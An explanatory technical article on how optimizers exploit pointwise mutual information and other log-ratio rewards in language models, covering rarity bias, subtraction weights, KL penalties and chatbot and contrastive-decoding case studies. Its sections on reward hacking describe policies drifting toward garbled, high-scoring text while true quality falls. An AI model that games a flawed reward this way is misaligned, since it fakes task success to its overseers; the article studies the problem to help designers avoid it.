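# How optimizers exploit pointwise mutual information rewards in language models

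## Log ratios used as scores for text

A log-ratio reward scores a piece of text by subtracting its log-probability under one language model, or in one context, from its log-probability under another. The oldest score of this form is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which linguists took up around 1990 to find words that tend to occur together. In 2015, chatbot researchers applied it to whole replies, hoping for answers that fit the specific message rather than any message. As of 2026, log ratios also serve as rewards for training language models, where the scored text may be a summary, a line of reasoning or a single word.

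A log ratio is fairly harmless as a measurement, but it becomes a problem when used with an optimizer, meaning any procedure that searches for high-scoring text or trains a model to produce it. An optimizer has access only to the score, so it can cause reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but the quality the designers wanted does not. This can happen with a log ratio because it is a difference between two logarithms. It grows when the first rises or the second falls, and a text can lower the second without getting any better.

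### The probability of a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the beginning of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these conditional probabilities, a factorization that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, takes as the definition of a language model. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

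log p(y) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(y_T | all earlier tokens)

A text of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 has probability 0.009 and a natural log-probability of about −4.7. Each token adds zero or a negative number, so extending a text never raises its score. Raw log-probability also favours generic text such as "I don't know", which is a likely reply to almost any question.

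The subtracted term corrects for how easy a text is to predict on its own. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) explain why this matters for a model that writes running summaries of long documents. They want to reward a summary for making the answers to later questions predictable. The log-probability of the answers doesn't work as the reward by itself, because easy answers score well even with a useless summary and hard answers score badly even with a thorough one. So they subtract the log-probability of the same answers without the summary, which leaves the summary's own contribution.

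Write p for the probability that a score adds, the numerator, and q for the one it subtracts, the denominator. The log ratio splits into one difference per token:

log p(y) − log q(y) = Σ_t [ log p(y_t | earlier tokens) − log q(y_t | earlier tokens) ]

A token raises the score when p assigns it a higher probability than q does, and lowers the score when q assigns the higher probability. This is a large part of the score's appeal for training, since a trainer can credit or blame individual tokens instead of only scoring the whole output. Some methods also multiply the second term by a subtraction weight μ, which makes the score log p(y) − μ log q(y).

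### Pointwise mutual information and its average

PMI compares how often two particular items occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if two items are independent, positive if they occur together more often than chance predicts, and negative if they do so less often. Robert Fano defined the quantity in 1961, and Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, applied it to pairs of English words, such as "set off". In a corpus of 7.3 million words, "set" occurs about 250 times per million words and "off" about 556 times. If the two words occurred independently, "set off" would appear about once in the corpus. It appears nearly 70 times, which gives a PMI of 6.1 bits (logarithms to base 2). In a different corpus, 44 million words of American newswire,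 the PMI was 6.2.

PMI is unstable when counts are small, so Church and Hanks ignored every pair that they had seen five times or fewer. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* notes that very rare words tend to have very high PMI. Its worked example uses 11,716 co-occurrences in Wikipedia between four words and five neighbouring words. "Strawberry" and "sugar" occur together only 19 times but have a PMI of 5.51 bits, higher than the 4.38 bits for "cherry" and "pie", which occur together 442 times.

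Mutual information is the average PMI over all pairs, weighted by each pair's probability. For the counts in that example, the average is about 0.26 bits. "Cherry" with "pie" contributes 0.17 bits of this, while "strawberry" with "sugar", the pair with the highest PMI in the table, contributes less than 0.01 bits.

The average is never negative, because it is a case of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

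KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

The KL divergence of P from Q is the log ratio of P to Q averaged over samples from P. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Mutual information is the KL divergence of the joint distribution of x and y from the one they would have if they were independent.

A single odd pair also can't raise the average very far. While the pair is rare, it carries almost no weight. If it becomes common, p(x) and p(y) rise along with p(x, y), and the PMI falls. The most a single pair can add is about 0.53 bits, whatever its pointwise value. A pointwise score has no such limit. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), which rewards a reasoning step for making a known answer more likely, likewise distinguishes mutual information, which averages over all possible outcomes, from PMI, which scores a particular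 step against a particular answer.

Averaging a pointwise reward over thousands of training outputs doesn't restore the protection, because the outputs no longer come from the distribution that the probabilities describe. The log ratio log(p/q) averages to zero or more over samples from p, and to zero or less over samples from q. If a model is trained to raise the ratio while p and q stay fixed, the average over its samples can climb towards the highest pointwise value the model can reach.

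The terminology is confusing. Fano used "mutual information" for the pointwise quantity, as did Church and Hanks. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) call their chatbot objective Maximum Mutual Information, although they maximize the PMI of one message and one reply.

### Forwards and backwards

Let y be the text being optimized and x the text that y answers or should predict. Their joint probability factors as either p(y | x) p(x) or p(x | y) p(y), so there are two ways to write PMI.

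Forward: log p(y | x) − log p(y)

Backward: log p(x | y) − log p(x)

On a table of counts, computing the ratio in either direction gives exactly the same result. In the Wikipedia example, "pie" makes up 91% of the neighbours of "cherry" and 4.4% of neighbours overall, a ratio of 20.8. In the other direction, "cherry" accounts for 86% of the occurrences of "pie" and 4.1% of all occurrences, also a ratio of 20.8.

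With language models, the agreement is not guaranteed, because it holds only if all four terms come from a single joint distribution. Li and colleagues trained one network to predict replies from messages and a second, with the pairs swapped, to predict messages from replies. This training does not force the two networks to be consistent. Even a single network may violate the equality when it reads different prompts. In *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) need the equality to interpret a reward as PMI. They assume it and state clearly that training does not guarantee it.

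The separate terms are also unreliable. *PromptNCE* (2026) points out that a well-calibrated absolute probability is hard to get from a language model. It proposes asking the model to pick the true item from a set that also contains distractors, which recovers PMI up to a constant for that set. The unconditional term p(y) is hard to estimate because a model always reads some context. Jeong and colleagues approximate it by putting a placeholder such as "(no summary available)" where the summary would go.

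Averaged over real pairs of texts, errors in the numerator can only lower the log ratio, and errors in the denominator can only raise it. For any one text, either error can raise or lower the log ratio, and an optimizer will settle on texts where the errors inflate the score.

Where y stands in the formula matters as much as the errors do. In the forward form it appears in both terms, so the score rewards a reply for being likely after this message and also for being unlikely in general. In the backward form the subtracted term, log p(x), does not depend on y at all. Subtracting it changes no ranking among candidates, and the optimizer is left to maximize log p(x | y), in which nothing requires y to be readable. Li and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to turn the weighted forward score into a mixture:

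log p(y | x) − μ log p(y) = (1 − μ) log p(y | x) + μ log p(x | y) − μ log p(x)

The last term is constant for a given message, so it can be dropped. The score is the ordinary likelihood at μ = 0 and only the backward likelihood at μ = 1, where the forward likelihood cancels. The two sides are mathematically the same objective, but when separate networks compute the likelihoods, they give different replies the highest score.

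Jeong and colleagues use both forms in the same reward. The part that rewards a summary for helping to predict answers is backward, since it scores the probability of the answers given the summary. For the part that keeps the summary faithful to its source, they considered the backward form but rejected it. Under that form, a summary could add invented sentences to true ones without lowering its score, since the source need not become any harder to reconstruct. They used the forward form instead, which scores every token of the summary. A claim with no support in the source is no more likely with the source than without it, so it scores zero or less.

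### Optimizers, from a short list to a retrained model

Reranking is the weakest optimizer in common use. A model generates a list of candidates using its ordinary probabilities, and the log ratio is used to choose among them. Li and colleagues rerank for the backward form because p(x | y) can't be computed until the reply y is complete. Every candidate is already fairly probable under the model, which limits how bad a choice the score can produce. It also limits the benefit if the list contains no good candidates.

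Beam search builds text one token at a time. At each step it extends all its partial texts, scores the extensions and keeps the best B. With B = 1 this is greedy search, which takes the top token at each step. Li and colleagues set B to 200 and stopped replies at 20 tokens. The forward log ratio is available at every token, so it can guide the beam directly, and the search may then find texts that would never have made the list for reranking.

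Policy-gradient training goes further and changes the model. In this setting the language model under training is the policy, written π, a distribution over outputs y for each prompt x. The trainer samples outputs, scores them, and moves the parameters along the gradient

∇J = E_{y∼π} [ Σ_t A_t ∇ log π(y_t | x, earlier tokens) ]

where A_t, the advantage, is the amount by which the reward for token t beats a baseline. Tokens with a positive advantage become likelier. The next round of samples comes from the altered policy, so each round of search begins where the last one ended, and a kind of text that the original model almost never wrote can become routine. Lambert describes reinforcement learning as an optimizer strong enough to pull all the reward it can out of its environment. One of his examples is a model that repeats rare tokens because they happen to raise its score. He separates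 this from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new examples of its task, while an over-optimized one really has improved on the measured task, and the fault lies with the measure.

The usual brake is a KL penalty. The trainer keeps a reference model π_ref, a fixed or slowly changing model that is most often the policy's own starting point, and maximizes

E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

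A small β lets the policy optimize the reward more strongly. In token-level implementations, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty at each token is roughly β(log π − log π_ref), so the penalty is also based on a log ratio. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the penalty only restricts how far a policy can move, while the policy still maximizes the same faulty reward. Some recent large training runs have omitted the penalty.

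The penalized objective has an exact solution, and this is where the implicit reward comes from. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, restate the result. If π is the optimal policy for a reward r, then

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

with Z(x) depending on the prompt alone. Read from right to left, the equation assigns a reward to any trained model, namely the one for which that model would be optimal. Up to the constant, it is β times the log ratio of the trained model to its reference.

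Yang and colleagues find the same structure in on-policy distillation, where a student model writes and a teacher model scores each token by log π_teacher − log π_student. Adding and subtracting log π_ref turns this into a reward of log (π_teacher / π_ref) with a KL penalty at β = 1. Because the original score has the student's probability in its denominator, its average can't exceed zero, and the student has no more to gain once it matches the teacher and the average reaches zero. In self-distillation with privileged context, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a solution or an error message. Assuming a single joint distribution, Shen and colleagues show that the token rewards for an output sum to the PMI between that output and the extra information.

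The table compares these rewards with contrastive decoding, which subtracts a small model's log-probability from a large model's. Information gain, which includes the summary reward for predicting answers, is the only row that uses the probability of some other text given the optimized text.

| Reward | Numerator: probability of… | Denominator: probability of… | What is being optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
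| Dialogue decoding (forward PMI) | the reply, given the message | the reply, with no message | the reply, by beam search or reranking |
| Contrastive decoding | the text under a large model | the text under a small model | the text, during decoding |
| Information gain | a known target, given a thought, question, search or summary | the same target without it | the thought, question, search or summary |
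| Implicit reward | the output under a trained model | the output under its reference model | the policy that writes the output |
| On-policy distillation | the student's output under the teacher | the same output under the student | the student |
| Self-distillation with privileged context | the model's output when its prompt includes a solution or feedback | the same output without that information | the model without the extra information |

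## What the highest log ratio selects

### Rare pairs have the highest ceiling

Two events can't occur together more often than either occurs at all, so p(x, y) is never larger than p(x) or p(y). From this, Williams (2022), in *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information*, derives a ceiling on PMI:

PMI(x, y) ≤ min[ −log p(x), −log p(y) ]

The maximum possible PMI is higher for rare events than for common ones. In a corpus of a million tokens, two words that each occur once, side by side, have p(x) = p(y) = p(x, y) = 10⁻⁶, so their PMI is log₂ 10⁶, or 19.9 bits. A pair that occurs a thousand times, and whose words never appear apart, has a PMI of only 10 bits. The second pair has a thousand times as much evidence behind it, but ranking by PMI puts the first pair higher.

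Real corpora show the same pattern. Church and Hanks list things people drink, extracted by a parser from a year of newswire. Martinis score highest, at 12.6 bits from only three occurrences, followed by beer at 9.9 bits from 29 and water at 7.2 bits from 43. *Collocations*, a chapter of Manning and Schütze's 1999 textbook, shows that if two words occur only together, their PMI equals −log p(y), so it rises as the words get rarer. The chapter concludes that PMI is a good measure of independence, because independent words score zero at any frequency, but a bad measure of dependence.

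Noise in small counts is part of the problem. Manning and Schütze took ten two-word sequences that each occurred once in a set of 1,000 newspaper articles. "Schwartz eschews" scored highest, at 16.95 bits, far above "marijuana growing" at 9.21. When they extended the count to about 23,000 articles, six of the ten sequences still occurred only once, and their scores were still inflated.

But more data would not remove the bias, because PMI depends on rarity even when every probability is exact. Williams shows this by holding the odds ratio fixed. The odds ratio is the odds of y when x occurs divided by the odds of y when x doesn't occur, and rescaling the counts to make x or y more common doesn't change it. At an odds ratio of 16, PMI is 0.68 bits when each event happens half the time and 3.96 bits when each happens one time in a thousand. In records of a smallpox outbreak in Sheffield, about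 12% of people were unvaccinated, and the PMI between being unvaccinated and dying was 2.3 bits. Rescaling the table so that half the people are unvaccinated lowers the PMI to 0.87 bits, even though the odds ratio is the same and the vaccine protects people equally well.

High scores can also go to the wrong item when counts are large. In the French and English records of the Canadian parliament, the correct translation of "chambre" is "house", and the two appear in matching sentences 31,950 times. But PMI gives "house" a slightly higher score with "communes" (4.2 bits) than with "chambre" (4.1 bits). "Chambre des communes" is the House of Commons, so 92% of the sentences with "communes" have "house" in their translation, compared with 87% for "chambre". The score correctly measures how well one word predicts the other, but the best predictor isn't always the translation Manning and Schütze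 wanted.

The ceiling is much higher for whole texts than for words. In *Surprisingly large MI scores*, a message to a mailing list for corpus linguists, Evert points out that longer word sequences have such a low expected frequency that one or two occurrences can produce a very high score. A text of 20 tokens has a ceiling of 86 bits if each token has a probability of 1 in 20, and 312 bits if each has a probability of 1 in 50,000.

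With exact probabilities, no reply to a fixed message x can have a PMI above −log p(x). That limit depends on all the terms coming from a single joint distribution. When networks supply the terms, the forward score, log p(y | x) − log p(y), keeps only the upper bound −log p(y), because log p(y | x) can't be positive. This bound rises as the reply gets longer or less fluent. The backward score, log p(x | y) − log p(x), still can't exceed −log p(x) for any y.

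### Corrections for rarity

The simplest correction is to drop rare pairs, as Church and Hanks did. They call their cutoff "simple but arbitrary" and would have preferred a significance test. The blog post *collocations 2* (matpalm, 2011), which ranks word pairs from Wikipedia by PMI, uses a cutoff of 5,000 that its author calls "purely a magic number". Before the cutoff, the highest-ranked pairs included rare ones such as "LW1X LW4X" and "UG-211 GB-HMF", and about half of such pairs seemed to be parsing errors. A cutoff removes these but doesn't change the ranking of the remaining pairs, so rarer ones still have an advantage. Manning and Schütze say that a cutoff only lessens the problem's effects.

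Laplace smoothing is a less abrupt method that adds a constant to every count before calculating the probabilities. Turney and Pantel explain in *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010) that this pulls PMI towards zero, strongly for small counts and hardly at all for large ones. Drug-safety researchers, who use PMI to search for side effects, have a similar tool. Williams describes a Bayesian method from 1999 that shrinks estimates when the counts are low. These methods deal with noise, but they don't alter the dependence on rarity that remains when the counts are large. *A Statistical Inference Framework for PMI Estimation and SGNS Word Embeddings* (2026) still warns against relying on a single PMI estimate for low-frequency pairs.

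Normalized PMI, which Gerlof Bouma proposed in 2009, goes after the ceiling itself:

NPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / [ −log p(x, y) ]

Two words that occur only together now score exactly 1, whatever their frequency. In the million-token corpus, the pair seen once no longer outranks the pair seen a thousand times, but it still ties with it for first place. Role and Nadif (2011), in *Handling the Impact of Low Frequency Events on Co-occurrence Based Measures*, compared the measures on 70,922 word pairs from French Wikipedia and found that normalizing reduced the bias only slightly. For example, PMI ranks "basidiomycota" with "champignon" (a class of fungi and the French for mushroom) above "chanson" with "single", a pair about nine times as common. Normalized PMI keeps that order, with scores of 0.92 and 0.91.

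A family of scores called PMI^k has a stronger effect. It raises the joint probability to the power k:

PMI^k(x, y) = log [ p(x, y)^k / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Setting k = 2 reverses the ranking of the two French pairs, but k = 3 can overcorrect. Role and Nadif list the words most associated with "football" in Wikipedia titles and categories. PMI ranks "midfielder", "midfielders" and "cornerbacks" highest, while PMI³ ranks "league", "clubs" and "england" highest.

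This family turns out to be the subtraction weight μ in another form. Fix x and rank the possible y. Since p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x), and p(x) is now a constant, PMI^k gives the same order as

log p(y | x) − (1/k) log p(y)

So PMI² is equivalent to a subtraction weight of 0.5, and PMI³ to a weight of one third. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, also lower the weight in effect, using a correction from the word-embedding program word2vec. They raise the counts of context words to the power 0.75 before turning them into the denominator's probabilities, which makes rare contexts look more common. For a fixed word, this ranks contexts as a subtraction weight of 0.75 would. The correction improved their PMI-based word representations by more than three points per task on average. They suspect that part of the gain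 comes from reducing PMI's bias towards rare words.

### Three replies to one message

The weight μ matters more when an optimizer chooses among whole replies. Suppose a chatbot has three candidate replies y to a message x. The dull one is "I don't know", the specific one answers the question, and the garbled one is a broken string that happens to include an unusual word from the message. The last three columns give log p(y | x) − μ log p(y), in natural logarithms.

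| Reply | p(y given x) | p(y) | Ratio | μ = 0 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | −2.3 | −0.8 | 0.7 |
| Specific | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 100 | −3.9 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| Garbled | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1,000 | −16.1 | −4.6 | 6.9 |

These probabilities could all come from one joint distribution, provided that the message has a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. The garbled reply is a thousand times more likely after this message than in general, and PMI measures that correctly. But the chatbot would give that reply only once in ten million conversations that began with this message.

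To see where the winner changes, compare a common reply a with a rarer reply b. The rarer one has the higher score when

μ > log [ p(a | x) / p(b | x) ] / log [ p(a) / p(b) ]

The specific reply is 5 times less likely than the dull one after this message and 250 times less likely in general, so it scores higher once μ passes log 5 / log 250, or 0.29. The garbled reply is 200,000 times less likely than the specific one after the message and 2 million times less likely in general, so it scores higher than the specific one once μ passes log 200,000 / log 2,000,000, or 0.84. A weight between 0.29 and 0.84 selects the specific reply, which is the one the designers wanted.

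Li and colleagues, who used this weighted score for their chatbot, argued that in theory garbling should not happen for any μ below 1, because the first term should always penalize an ungrammatical sentence more than the second rewards it. The example contradicts this for μ between 0.84 and 1. Their argument works only if garbled replies never have a higher PMI than fluent ones, which depends on the texts and can't be assumed. In practice they did get ungrammatical replies, which they attributed to the first term failing to penalize some sentences.

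Errors in the networks can cause the same failure without any real association. A garbled reply that has nothing to do with the message has a true ratio of 1, so its score at μ = 1 should be zero. But it ties with the specific reply if the numerator overstates its probability by a factor of 100. That requires overstating each token's probability by a factor of 2.5 in a five-token reply, but by only 12% in a forty-token reply. An optimizer can search an enormous number of unlikely strings, and it needs to find only one where the errors multiply to a factor that large.

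A lower weight helps a lot. At μ = 0.5, an unrelated garbled reply with p(y) = 10⁻¹⁰ needs an overstatement by a factor of about 140,000 to tie. The required factor grows as the reply becomes less likely, whereas at μ = 1 it is always 100.

### A KL penalty as a subtraction weight

Training with a KL penalty leads to the same formula. Solving the implicit-reward equation for the policy gives a reweighted version of the reference model:

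π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the penalized objective gives

E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The policy appears only in the last term, which is zero when π = π\* and negative otherwise, so π\* is the exact optimum, though actual training only approaches it. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call π\* an exponential tilting of the reference and note that nobody can sample from it exactly, because each token would require a sum over every possible continuation.

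Now let the reward be the PMI of message and reply, and let the reference be the same model that supplies the numerator, p(y | x). Then

log π\*(y | x) = (1 + 1/β) [ log p(y | x) − (1 / (1 + β)) log p(y) ] + constant

The bracket is the weighted score from before, with

μ = 1 / (1 + β)

The most likely text under the optimal policy is the one that a perfect search would pick with that subtraction weight, so a KL penalty affects the most likely text in the same way as a weight below 1. With no penalty, μ is 1. The 0.75 power from word2vec corresponds to a β of one third, and PMI^k corresponds to β = k − 1. In the example, the most likely reply is the dull one for β above 2.43, the specific one for β between 0.19 and 2.43, and the garbled one for β below 0.19.

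The result depends on which model the penalty refers to. If the reference is the denominator instead, as when a trainer scales up the log ratio of a teacher to its base model, the optimum that Yang and colleagues derive implies μ = 1 − β for β up to 1. At β = 1 nothing is subtracted, and the best policy is the numerator model.

The equivalence also covers only the single most likely text. A trained chatbot normally samples its replies, so the number of bad texts matters as well as their individual scores. There are far more ways to garble a sentence than to say "I don't know". Suppose there are 100,000 garbled replies, each with the probabilities given above, for a total probability of 1% under the reference model. Under π\*, their total weight is 0.01 × 1,000^(1/β), compared with 0.02 × 100^(1/β) for the specific reply. As β falls, the garbled group overtakes the specific reply at β = 3.3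 and the dull one at β = 2.7, when each garbled reply is still very unlikely on its own.

The table shows how the probability is divided among these replies, leaving out everything else the chatbot might write.

| β | Dull | Specific | Garbled, all 100,000 | Most likely single reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 77% | 15% | 8% | Dull |
| 5 | 56% | 25% | 19% | Dull |
| 2.2 | 26% | 31% | 44% | Specific |
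| 1 | 2% | 16% | 82% | Specific |
| 0.5 | under 0.1% | 2% | 98% | Specific |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | Garbled |

At β = 1, the specific reply is 20,000 times as likely as any one garbled reply, but about five samples in six are garbled. No value of β gives the specific reply the largest share of samples. By the time it passes the dull reply, at β = 2.43, the garbled replies together are already more likely than either. A developer who checked the policy by searching for the best-scoring text could miss the problem, because the search would return the specific reply over a wide range of β.

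The share of specific replies peaks at about 31%, near β = 2.2, and falls on either side, while the average reward keeps rising as β shrinks. This is a small example of reward hacking. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain regularity conditions, true quality has at most one turning point as optimization gets stronger, such as the peak here. They call this peak the hacking threshold. Finding it requires some measure of true quality, because the reward keeps rising after the peak.

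### How often high ratios turn up by chance

The previous examples make log ratios look dangerous at any setting, but very high values are rare in text that nobody has optimized. Let p be the numerator and q the denominator, and draw texts from q. The average value of p(y)/q(y) is

Σ_y q(y) × p(y)/q(y) = Σ_y p(y) ≤ 1

where the sums run over texts that q can produce. Markov's inequality says that a quantity which is never negative, and averages at most 1, can reach a value c no more than 1/c of the time. Setting c = e^t gives

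P( log [ p(y)/q(y) ] ≥ t ) ≤ e^(−t)

A sample from q therefore has at most a one in 1,000 chance of reaching a ratio of 1,000, and at most a one in a million chance of reaching a ratio of a million. Exact log ratios are light-tailed under the denominator q, so the chance of a high value falls at least exponentially as the value rises. Heavy-tailed errors in a reward, by contrast, can defeat a KL penalty. The bound also limits reranking. If a system draws 200 texts from q and keeps the one with the highest ratio, its chance of finding a ratio of a million or more is at most 200 in a million.

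The bound implies little about samples from distributions other than the denominator p(y). Together, the 100,000 garbled replies make up one in 100,000 samples from p(y), well within the limit of one in a thousand. The same replies, with the same scores, make up one in a hundred samples from the numerator p(y | x), which conditions on the message, and most of the output of the policy trained with β = 1.

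The bound holds even if both language models are inaccurate, as long as each one's probabilities sum to at most 1 and the samples come from the denominator model. Accuracy becomes necessary when the samples are human writing. Suppose a string of emoji appears in 1% of real messages. The numerator correctly gives it a probability of 1%, but a badly trained denominator gives it one in a million. The ratio is then 10,000, and it occurs in one message out of a hundred, which is a hundred times as often as the bound allows.

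Choosing the best of many samples makes such errors more damaging, because with more candidates the top score is more likely to belong to a text that the reward overrates. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Errors in a log ratio can be especially large for texts with tiny probabilities. An error of 10⁻⁷ makes no practical difference to the dull reply, whose probability is 0.10, but it multiplies a garbled reply's ratio by about a thousand if that reply's true probability is 10⁻¹⁰.

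The bound may fail for the backward score, because a network that predicts x from y gives probabilities that sum to 1 over x, while the optimizer varies y. The bound holds only if the average of p(x | y) over samples from p(y) is no more than the p(x) in the denominator. A true joint distribution always meets this condition, but networks may not. Information-gain rewards use the backward score. They still can't exceed −log p(x), but if the condition fails, a large share of ordinary samples could come close to that ceiling before any optimization.

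## Dull and garbled replies when decoding subtracts a language model

In 2015, Li and colleagues applied log ratios to chatbot replies and encountered both dull and garbled ones. They trained their networks in the ordinary way and applied the log ratio only during decoding, the step that turns a model's probabilities into text, so they could change the subtraction weight μ without retraining. Because the networks stayed fixed, every bad reply came from the score, the search or errors already in the networks.

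### Why likelihood selects "I don't know"

A network trained on 20 million pairs of film subtitles gave its highest score to "I don't know" as a reply to "What is your name?" That reply had an average log-probability per token of −0.91, compared with −1.55 for "My name is Robert". For "How old are you?", the scores were −0.79 for "I don't know" and −1.64 for "Twenty-five".

The probabilities may be correct even when the most likely reply is dull. "I don't know" makes up 0.45% of the subtitle sentences, which is a lot for one phrase, while the probability of an informative answer is split among many alternatives. Suppose 90% of people answer the question with a name, spread evenly over 1,000 names. Each name then has a probability of 0.09%, so a dull reply that only 1% of people give is still the most likely.

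In the subtitle experiments, four stock phrases such as "I don't know what you are talking about" made up 32% of all replies. Searching harder for the most likely reply did not help. On Twitter conversations, greedy search gave more varied replies than beam search with a beam size of 200, and its replies matched human ones slightly better. Li and colleagues attribute the variety to search errors, since greedy search sometimes missed the dull reply. They preferred to fix the objective rather than rely on those errors.

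### Subtraction and its repairs

Their new objective, the weighted forward score log p(y | x) − μ log p(y), produced ungrammatical replies. The researchers had expected any μ below 1 to prevent this. The ungrammatical parts tended to come late, especially in long replies.

Li and colleagues explain this by the way their networks read. Each predicted word enters the network's memory, so the message has less and less influence on the next prediction. When the message has no influence left, both networks are estimating the same probability, and the score for a token is roughly

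(1 − μ) log p(y_t | earlier tokens) + the networks' errors

At μ = 0.9, a tenth of the usual penalty for an unlikely word remains. A word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 normally lowers the score by 9.2 in natural logarithms, but here the reduction is 0.92. If the word's probability in the numerator is 2.5 times too high, the penalty disappears.

Their first repair was to subtract only over the first k words. The early words largely determine the rest of the sentence, so penalizing dull openings does most of the work, and the later words go back to ordinary likelihood. A gradual fade worked no better than a sharp cutoff. They also added a reward γ for each of the N tokens in the reply:

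log p(y | x) − μ Σ_{t ≤ k} log p(y_t | earlier tokens) + γN

Without the length term, every word after the first k could only lower the score, which would favour short replies.

They set μ and γ with minimum error rate training, a method from machine translation that searches for the weights with the best results on a chosen measure. They used BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with replies that people wrote, so the amount subtracted depended on an outside measure. They tuned the weights on lists of finished replies from a beam of 200.

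To use the backward score, Li and colleagues reranked a list of likely, generally grammatical replies by combining each reply's likelihood with p(x | y) and a length term. Tuning on BLEU gave the forward and backward probabilities roughly equal weight, which corresponds to μ of about 0.5 if the two networks are consistent. This value is well inside the range where the specific reply is selected in the three-reply example.

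The table gives their main results. Distinct-2 is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the number of words generated.

| Method | Twitter BLEU | Twitter distinct-2 | Subtitles BLEU | Subtitles distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, beam of 200 | 4.31 | 0.107 | 1.28 | 0.014 |
| Likelihood, greedy | 4.51 | 0.148 | – | – |
| Subtraction | 4.86 | 0.175 | 1.74 | 0.066 |
| Backward reranking | 5.22 | 0.270 | 1.44 | 0.030 |

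Reranking did best on Twitter, but subtraction did best on film subtitles. (The paper prints the reranker's subtitle score as 1.44 and its gain as 28.2%, which would make the score 1.64, but subtraction scores higher either way.) Li and colleagues attribute the reranker's weaker subtitle result to the network's candidates, which were nearly all dull and left it little to choose from. Subtraction doesn't depend on such a list because it guides the search itself. The list's size mattered less than its variety, since cutting the beam from 200 to 20 on Twitter lowered the reranker's BLEU by only about 2%.

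Variety alone is poor evidence of quality. An older phrase-based translation system reached a distinct-2 of 0.351 on Twitter, higher than any method in the table, but its BLEU was only 3.60. Human judges preferred backward reranking to the translation system by an average margin of 0.29, where zero means no preference. They also preferred it to likelihood with a beam of 200, by 0.11, and to greedy search, by 0.08. They rated the reranker's replies 3.84 out of 5 for overall quality.

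These judgments don't show how often subtraction produces garbled text, because the paired comparisons tested the reranker, and Li and colleagues told judges to prefer replies that were specific to the message. For subtraction, they report automatic scores and sample replies. Some samples are good, such as "Not long enough. Sorry, sir." in answer to "How much time do you have here?" Others are odd, such as "I know him as much" in answer to "This has nothing to do with him."

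### Subtracting a weaker model

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) subtracts a different model. Its score is the log-probability under a large "expert" model, such as OPT-13B, minus the log-probability under a small "amateur" from the same family, such as OPT-125M, which has about a hundredth of the parameters. Both models tend to repeat themselves and drift off topic, but the amateur does this more, so subtracting it should remove those faults. If the amateur is instead the expert with most of the prompt hidden, the score becomes the 2015 chatbot objective at μ = 1.

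On Wikipedia text, the expert assigned an average log-probability per token of −0.79 to repetitive text and −3.20 to human writing, so likelihood strongly favours repetition. The log ratio favours human writing, which scored 0.62 compared with 0.21 for repetition. Ordinary samples from the expert scored 0.59, almost as high as human writing.

Used alone, the score also rewards nonsense. In a sentence where "1961" was a correct next token, "NetMessage" had the highest log ratio in the vocabulary. The expert gave "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the amateur gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both probabilities were correctly near zero, but they differed by a factor of about 37,500. The expert gave "1961" a probability of 0.1, so it could have scored higher than "NetMessage" only if the amateur had given it a probability below about 3 in a million.

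A lower subtraction weight μ would have prevented this error. By the crossover formula for two candidates, "NetMessage" can't outscore "1961" at any μ below 0.57, however much probability the amateur gives "1961". At μ = 0.5, an error in a tiny denominator has half the effect on the score that it has at μ = 1, while the expert's log-probability keeps its full weight.

The score can also reject tokens that are obviously right. After the fragment "unic", the ending of "unicorn" has a log ratio of only 0.0006, lower than that of many bad continuations, because both models give it a probability of about 0.99.

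Li, Holtzman and colleagues fix both problems with a plausibility constraint. At each step, the search may use a token w only if

p_expert(w | earlier tokens) ≥ α × (the expert's highest probability for any token)

They set α to 0.1 throughout. If the expert gives its most likely token a probability above 0.909, the other tokens together have less than a tenth of that probability, so only the most likely token remains a candidate. The ending of "unicorn" is then chosen whatever its log ratio. If the expert is uncertain, several tokens remain, and the one with the highest log ratio is favoured.

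Removing the constraint garbled the output. With GPT-2 XL as the expert, MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text on a scale up to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is, rose from 18 to about 200,000. Treating all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens as equally likely would give a perplexity of only about 50,000. The diversity score still rose from 0.89 to the maximum of 1.0, because random tokens rarely repeat.

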